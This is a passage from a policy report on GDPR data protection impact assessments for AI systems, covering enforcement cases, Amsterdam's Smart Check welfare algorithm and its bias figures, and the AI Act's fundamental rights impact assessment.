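Low numbers of prior consultations do not prove that controllers are understating their risks. Some controllers will have found effective safeguards, and others will have dropped the project. The procedure was also meant for exceptional cases, and a project with a high residual risk will often fail the proportionality test before it reaches the regulator. The counts alone cannot separate these explanations, because controllers do not routinely file their DPIAs and nobody knows how many exist.

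A regulator does not have to accept a DPIA's low risk score. According to the Article 29 Working Party, a controller can be fined for carrying out a DPIA incorrectly or failing to consult the regulator when required, as well as for having no DPIA at all. The maximum fine is the same in each case, and it is twice as high for breaches of the GDPR's basic principles, such as processing without a legal basis. When a regulator finds both kinds of breach, the weak DPIA is usually the smaller part of the case.

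### Fines and court rulings on facial recognition

A school in Skellefteå, Sweden, used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils for three weeks in 2018. In August 2019, the Swedish regulator, then called Datainspektionen, fined the municipality's upper secondary school board 200,000 kronor, a little under €20,000. The board had relied on the pupils' consent, but the regulator rejected this because pupils depend on their school.

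The board had a risk assessment, but Datainspektionen found that it did not properly assess the risks to the pupils' rights and freedoms, or whether the processing was proportionate to its purpose. Taking attendance is a modest purpose that a teacher can achieve by calling out names. The regulator also held that the board should have consulted it under Article 36, because the project combined new technology with children's biometric data and the board had not shown that it had reduced the risk. A controller can therefore breach Article 36 even if its own assessment did not find a high risk. The fine covered all the infringements together, so the share for the poor DPIA is unknown.

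Ireland's Department of Social Protection had a much larger system, which used facial matching to detect people registering twice for its Public Services Card. In June 2025 the DPC found that the Department had no valid legal basis for collecting the biometric data, and that its DPIA lacked required details on necessity, proportionality and risk. The DPC fined the Department €550,000, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. It also issued an order that is a greater threat to a government department than the fine. The Department had to stop the biometric processing within nine months unless it could identify a valid legal basis.

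The leading UK judgment is *Bridges v South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. The police had used live facial recognition at public events, comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The court applied section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018, the law-enforcement counterpart of Article 35, but the two duties are similar enough that the reasoning matters to other controllers.

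The force had written a DPIA, and a lower court had found it adequate. The Court of Appeal accepted that the document tried to deal with privacy, and rejected some of the criticisms of it. But the DPIA assumed that the deployments did not infringe the right to private life. The court held that they did, because the legal framework left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Because of this error, the DPIA had not properly assessed the risks or included measures to deal with them.

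The court dealt with bias under a different law, the public sector equality duty. The force had never established whether the software performed worse for people of a particular race or sex, and the manufacturer had refused to disclose details of its training data for commercial reasons. The court did not find that the software was biased. It found the manufacturer's refusal understandable but held that the police still had their own duty to check, so a public body buying AI in Britain cannot rely on a vendor's secrecy as a defence.

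Bridges won a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully. The force paid no fine.

### Chatbots and language models

Regulators have been slower to reach findings about generative AI. Snap launched My AI, a chatbot inside Snapchat, in February 2023 and extended it to all its UK users that April. In October the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice and invited Snap to respond. The ICO provisionally found that Snap's assessment before the launch had not adequately covered the risks of generative AI, particularly to children, who can use Snapchat from the age of 13. A final notice could have required Snap to stop offering the chatbot in the UK until it had produced an adequate assessment.

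Snap revised its DPIA, and in May 2024 the ICO accepted the new version and closed the case without a fine. The ICO said its investigation had led Snap to review the risks more thoroughly and to show that it had suitable safeguards. That is an improvement, but My AI had been available for 15 months by then. Competitors might reasonably conclude that if their own DPIA is weak, they will only have to revise it.

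In August 2024, the DPC applied to the Irish High Court for an urgent order against X's use of European users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok, even though X had already shared a DPIA with the regulator. X had introduced an opt-out, but the DPC was concerned that it came after training had begun and that many users had gone without it. Timing is crucial for a DPIA because a safeguard introduced after data have gone into a model does little for the people whose data were used.

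X agreed within days to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. In September it made the commitment permanent, and the court struck out the proceedings. Because the case ended in an undertaking, no judge ruled on whether the DPIA was adequate. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into the training of Grok in April 2025.

In September 2024, the DPC opened an inquiry into whether Google had to carry out a DPIA before using Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2, a language model released in 2023, and whether it did so. A decision could settle how Article 35 applies to training a general-purpose model, when the developer does not yet know all the ways customers will use it. The DPC does not appear to have published a decision by December 2026. Google had begun replacing PaLM 2 with its Gemini models before the inquiry opened, so a ruling would come too late to affect PaLM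 2, though it could still affect how developers assess its successors.

### Supervision without a formal case

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) deals with AI developers mostly outside inquiries and courts. It has a large role because many of the biggest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. In September it reported that it had engaged with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025 (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The companies included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, and the products ranged from language models to age checks and facial recognition.

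The Data Protection Commission's (DPC) *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Companies bring their plans to the DPC before launch, and the regulator looks for significant risks while the companies can still change the design. Most engagements ended in recommendations. The DPC credits them with significant improvements in legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children.

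That is an average of 36 products a year at one regulator, nearly three times the number of prior consultations IMY received in 2025. The figures measure different things, but informal supervision reaches many AI products that Article 36 does not. It may also give companies less reason to use Article 36, since they can get the regulator's opinion without first declaring that their product poses a high residual risk.

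However, outsiders have to take much of the DPC's account on trust, because the regulator is reporting on its own success. Other companies also cannot learn where the legal limits are from a private recommendation as they can from a published decision. The DPC reviewed risk assessments among thousands of pages of company documents, but in its announcement it did not single out DPIAs as the cause of the improvements.

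A case in December again showed the limits of relying on companies' own assessments. AI agents can now connect to a user's email and private messages, and several companies had planned to train their models on data obtained this way. The Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) on 4 December that, after what it called extensive engagement, it had secured commitments from the companies not to do so. It considers such training a breach of the GDPR. It was also concerned about people who write to someone with an agent, since they are unlikely to know that the agent can read their messages.

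Several of the companies made similar commitments about special category data, such as health information, but the DPC's talks on that subject continue. The DPC has threatened further regulatory action if necessary.

The statement does not mention DPIAs, and there is no basis for crediting them with the result. Plans to train on private messages at this scale would almost certainly have required a DPIA. The DPC has not said whether the companies had DPIAs that approved the plans, ignored DPIAs that warned against them, or had not yet finished any.

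## How well DPIAs capture harms beyond privacy

Training a model on someone's private messages is a privacy problem, but many of the harms people fear from AI go beyond privacy. For example, a welfare system may flag migrants as suspicious more often than other people, or a hiring tool may disadvantage women.

The wording of the GDPR is wide enough to cover harms beyond privacy. The "rights and freedoms" in Article 35 go beyond privacy, as the 2017 guidelines recognise, and recital 75 lists the kinds of damage a controller should consider, including discrimination, financial loss and "any other significant economic or social disadvantage". Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) concludes in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that a DPIA must consider the risk of unfair or illegal discrimination.

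In one respect, a DPIA covers more than discrimination law. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines an online shop whose software finds that users of a certain browser are willing to pay more, and charges them more. Discrimination law does not help them, because browser choice is not a protected characteristic like sex or ethnicity. Recital 75 is not limited to protected characteristics, so the shop's DPIA should cover the surcharge if it is large enough to matter.

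Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri made the best-known case for the DPIA in *Algorithmic impact assessments under the GDPR* (2021), arguing that it can serve as an algorithmic impact assessment. The GDPR gives individuals rights against automated decisions and also makes companies govern their own systems. Someone who contests a refused loan sees one decision and cannot tell whether the model refuses women more often than men, but the lender can find out while preparing its DPIA. Kaminski and Malgieri argued that the lender can then reuse what it learns to explain the system to the public, affected groups and the individual applicant.

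*Data protection impact assessments* (Binns, 2017) describes the DPIA as regulated self-regulation. The law makes the lender find and control its own risks, and lets a regulator inspect how well it did so, rather than specifying which variables its model may use. This is attractive for AI because no regulator could write rules for every model and the lender knows its own model best. It also makes the result depend heavily on whether anyone checks the lender's work.

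### Harms that fall outside the assessment

The duty to carry out a DPIA applies only to the processing of personal data. A model that predicts that 80 per cent of the people in a postcode pay their bills late does not concern an identifiable person, as Zuiderveen Borgesius points out, so data protection law does not apply to the model itself. The law does apply once a lender uses the model on an applicant, so the remaining gap is decisions about places and things. For example, a bus company that cuts routes on the basis of anonymous passenger counts could leave a poor district without a bus service and not have to carry out a DPIA.

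Harms to groups and bystanders are harder for a DPIA to capture. Article 35(1) refers to the rights of "natural persons", but Article 35(7)(c), which sets out what the DPIA must contain, refers to those of data subjects. If a fraud model wrongly leads a city to stop a mother's benefits, her children lose that support too, even if the model holds no data about them. In 2016, an image search for "three black teenagers" returned many police mugshots, an example Zuiderveen Borgesius uses in a study for the Council of Europe and a later article. The people in the mugshots were data subjects, but the stereotype harms Black teenagers who appear in none of them.

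The best argument for considering people other than data subjects is that Article 35(7)(c) refers back to the wider wording of paragraph 1, and that nothing stops a controller from doing so. DPD en xarxa's template includes a question on its opening pages about effects on the rights of "third parties". A regulator would still find it easier to fault a controller for ignoring its data subjects than for ignoring other people, such as the data subjects' children. In *Beyond Data*, Mantelero proposes an assessment that starts instead from human rights and the ethical and social effects of AI.

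The guidelines have contributed to the problem. Their main text is broad, but their annex, a checklist for an acceptable DPIA, lists only the security risks of unauthorised access, unwanted changes and loss. Section 3.1 of the EDPB's draft template corrects this.

The GDPR requires fair processing, but *Fairness and Data Protection Impact Assessments* (Kasirzadeh and Clifford, 2021) found that regulators' guidance on DPIAs rarely mentioned fairness. The ICO's current AI guidance discusses fairness much more. The paper's other objection, that fairness depends on the context and the controller largely decides what counts as fair, still stands.

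In *A Risk to a Right?* (2016), Niels van Dijk, Raphaël Gellert and Kjetil Rommetveit raised the more basic objection that a right is not a quantity like risk, which comes in degrees and which a manager can reduce to an acceptable level. A court reviewing an interference with a right considers whether the interference has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. A company that scores the "risk to a right" may end up replacing that judgment with a number.

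The law limits how far privacy can be traded for other benefits, because a project must also pass a separate test of necessity and proportionality. This safeguard is less reassuring in practice. *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025), a study for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, quotes minutes from an ethics review of an Amsterdam project to find residents in need of financial help. The officials wrote that they would give up a little privacy to make people's livelihoods more secure, although they were still looking for the legal basis.

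### Who has a say and who can read the result

Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, lists three weaknesses of the DPIA: the controller does not have to publish it, no outsider has to review it, and the public has no right to comment. Controllers need to consult affected people only "where appropriate", and the 2017 guidelines merely encourage them to publish at least a summary.

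Bagchi's study shows how hard it can be for outsiders to obtain a DPIA. Bagchi asked the ten largest Dutch municipalities for the impact assessments of fraud-detection and risk-profiling algorithms in use since January 2022. The freedom-of-information law gives municipalities four weeks to respond, or six with an extension. Only Nijmegen met the deadline. Groningen took a few weeks longer, and Amsterdam and Utrecht overran by three to four months. Rotterdam put some documents online after seven months without replying to the request, and The Hague and Breda had still sent nothing when Bagchi finished writing. The law does not cover private companies, so an outsider can generally see a bank's DPIA only if the bank agrees.

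Some secrecy is reasonable. Utrecht withheld details of how it detects abusive landlords because landlords who knew the method could avoid it. That justifies withholding the indicators, but it is a weak reason to withhold a system's error rates for different groups or the legal basis, which Utrecht also blacked out in one place.

The data protection officer and the regulator can provide outside review of a DPIA, but the regulator rarely sees the document, as the low numbers of prior consultations suggest. The officer's advice was often hard to find in the DPIAs that Bagchi read. Some DPIAs said the text already incorporated the advice, which conceals whether the officer approved of the project or had serious doubts. In others, Bagchi could not tell whether anyone had asked the officer.

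### Studies of real assessments

Very few researchers have examined finished DPIAs for AI systems, and none of the work discussed here covers a representative sample. Bagchi's study comes closest, with documents on eleven algorithms or data analyses from four municipalities. Seven were meant to detect violations such as welfare fraud, and four to offer help, such as matching jobseekers to vacancies. Most applied fairly simple rules, and several had no DPIA. The better documents explained why each item of data was necessary, and nearly all set a period for deleting the data, but the cities hardly ever tested whether an algorithm had achieved its goal.

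The sample has limits. Bits of Freedom campaigns on these issues, and the cities that sent nothing may well have worse paperwork than the four that sent documents. A missing DPIA is also not necessarily a breach. Tilburg had no DPIA for any of its thirteen algorithms in the national register, but none of them was for profiling or fraud detection, so some may not have needed one.

For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries between February and April 2025. The participants included data protection officers, lawyers, consultants and engineers, and 19 worked in Europe. Many correctly described the DPIA as an assessment of risks to people, not to the organisation. Yet there was also a perception among them that organisations neglect data subjects' interests when they carry one out. Few followed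 an established method, and they rarely weighed one protection goal against another.

These are professionals' accounts, and nobody checked them against the documents. The researchers found participants through their own contacts and referrals, which probably favoured people who take the work seriously. If so, ordinary practice may be worse. Earlier research does not settle the matter either, because according to Wairimu and colleagues, studies of privacy assessments in practice often contradict each other, and few of the interview studies date from after the GDPR took effect.

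### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's abandoned Smart Check project can be studied in detail because the city did nearly everything that advocates of responsible AI recommend and then let outsiders examine the results. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

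The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists a DPIA, an AI impact assessment, a human rights assessment and a security scan for Amsterdam's welfare AI project. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, available from the Pulitzer Center.

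The Participation Council, an advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age, a change that the DPIA records. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The consultation had improved the model, but the council had no power to stop the project, and the city went ahead.

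The DPIA was also weak on questions that no bias test can answer. Bagchi reports that it relied on a general statutory task of checking benefits, although it acknowledged that the law described this task only in outline. The city's documents also stated that 95 per cent of applications were unclear or incomplete. A better form might have removed much of the need for a model, and a necessity assessment should examine such alternatives.

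When the city tested the first model in 2022, it was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch nationality, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag those with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Whether this made the model unfair, and to whom, depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for it:

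| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants come off worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications in the data merited investigation, against 47 per cent of the Dutch ones. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model generally cannot be equal on every measure at once. (The difference may itself be partly an artefact, since city staff had decided which applications merited investigation, and Amsterdam admitted that their labels were open to interpretation.)

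Amsterdam chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice is defensible but also political, and it illustrates Kasirzadeh and Clifford's point about who decides what is fair. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in the month the city planned to start the pilot.

The data scientists then changed the weights of Western and non-Western applicants in the training data, and the gap between them almost disappeared. They did not try to correct other differences, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The register entry nonetheless states that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

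The mid-2023 pilot used nearly 1,600 real applications and involved real investigations. The bias returned, but in the opposite direction. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also sent more people for investigation than before, although it was meant to send fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing them.

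Lighthouse Reports could explain part of this. More than half the training cases had merited investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice, so the model's threshold was probably too low. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have played a part because there were so few applications.

The project team wanted another year to refine the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of the city's social affairs, stopped the project after measurements on live cases showed bias. He later said it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that showed such bias. The city had spent an estimated €500,000 by the time he stopped it, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. No regulator had intervened, and neither the DPIA nor any of the other assessments had led the city to reject the project.

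The impact assessments still deserve some credit, since Amsterdam would not have measured discrimination if it had never thought about it. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The unfairness in Amsterdam continued after the city stopped Smart Check, because it returned to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

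### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some organisations that use high-risk AI systems to carry out a second assessment, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), before first use (Article 27). Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry one out for most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as deciding on welfare benefits. Any organisation that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life or health insurance must also carry one out.

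*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, gives Article 27's original start date of 2 August 2026. The EU postponed the rules for Annex III systems in 2026, and Article 27 now applies from 2 December 2027.

A FRIA must cover:

- the process in which the organisation will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
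- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) required by the AI Act fills some of the gaps in Article 35. It does not depend on the use of personal data, and the Act expressly mentions groups. The organisation must also report the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, whereas a controller sends its DPIA to a regulator only in special cases. Public authorities will have to enter summaries of both the FRIA and the DPIA in an EU database, most of which is open to the public.

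Where a DPIA already covers part of what a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) requires, the FRIA complements it, so the organisation does not have to describe the same system twice. DPD en xarxa's template starts with a shared description of the project, followed by the DPIA and then the FRIA. In the FRIA part, likelihood depends on the probability of a harm and people's exposure to it, and severity depends on the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to reverse it. Including that effort is useful because someone who can recover a lost benefit payment with a phone call is much better off than someone who has to go to court for the same payment.

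The template's DPIA part is weighted towards data security, which takes up about 18 of its roughly 40 pages, while "risks to people" get about two. The FRIA part is the last five pages. An organisation that is only required to do a DPIA could stop before the FRIA's risk matrices, having scored its security risks in detail and said much less about discrimination.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) illustrates an assessment that starts from rights. The European Commission published the note in May for EU-funded researchers, but it is not official EU guidance. One of its examples is a companion robot for schoolchildren. A DPIA would naturally begin with the recordings of the children's voices, but Mantelero begins with the values the robot may suggest to them, which could affect their freedom of thought and religion and their right to education. These effects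 could occur even if the children's data were perfectly secure.

Public bodies can build on the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) model from the Catalan Data Protection Authority (2025), which has tested it on real cases. The Croatian and Basque data protection authorities have adopted it. The Catalan authority recommends teams that combine knowledge of AI, fundamental rights and risk management, but such expertise is scarce. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers and users of high-risk AI and found that many did not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically.

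Smart Check is also a reason for caution, because Amsterdam had voluntarily done a human rights assessment and still discovered the new bias only in the pilot. The professionals Wairimu and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of building FRIAs on DPIAs, but some worried about assessment fatigue. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), co-produced by ECNL, warns against reducing the FRIA to a checklist.

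Most private employers will not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under the AI Act. The Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk, but a retailer that uses one to rank CVs is neither a public body nor a provider of public services. British organisations do not need a FRIA for AI they use in the UK either. For both groups, the DPIA remains the only impact assessment in which they must by law examine whether their tool discriminates.
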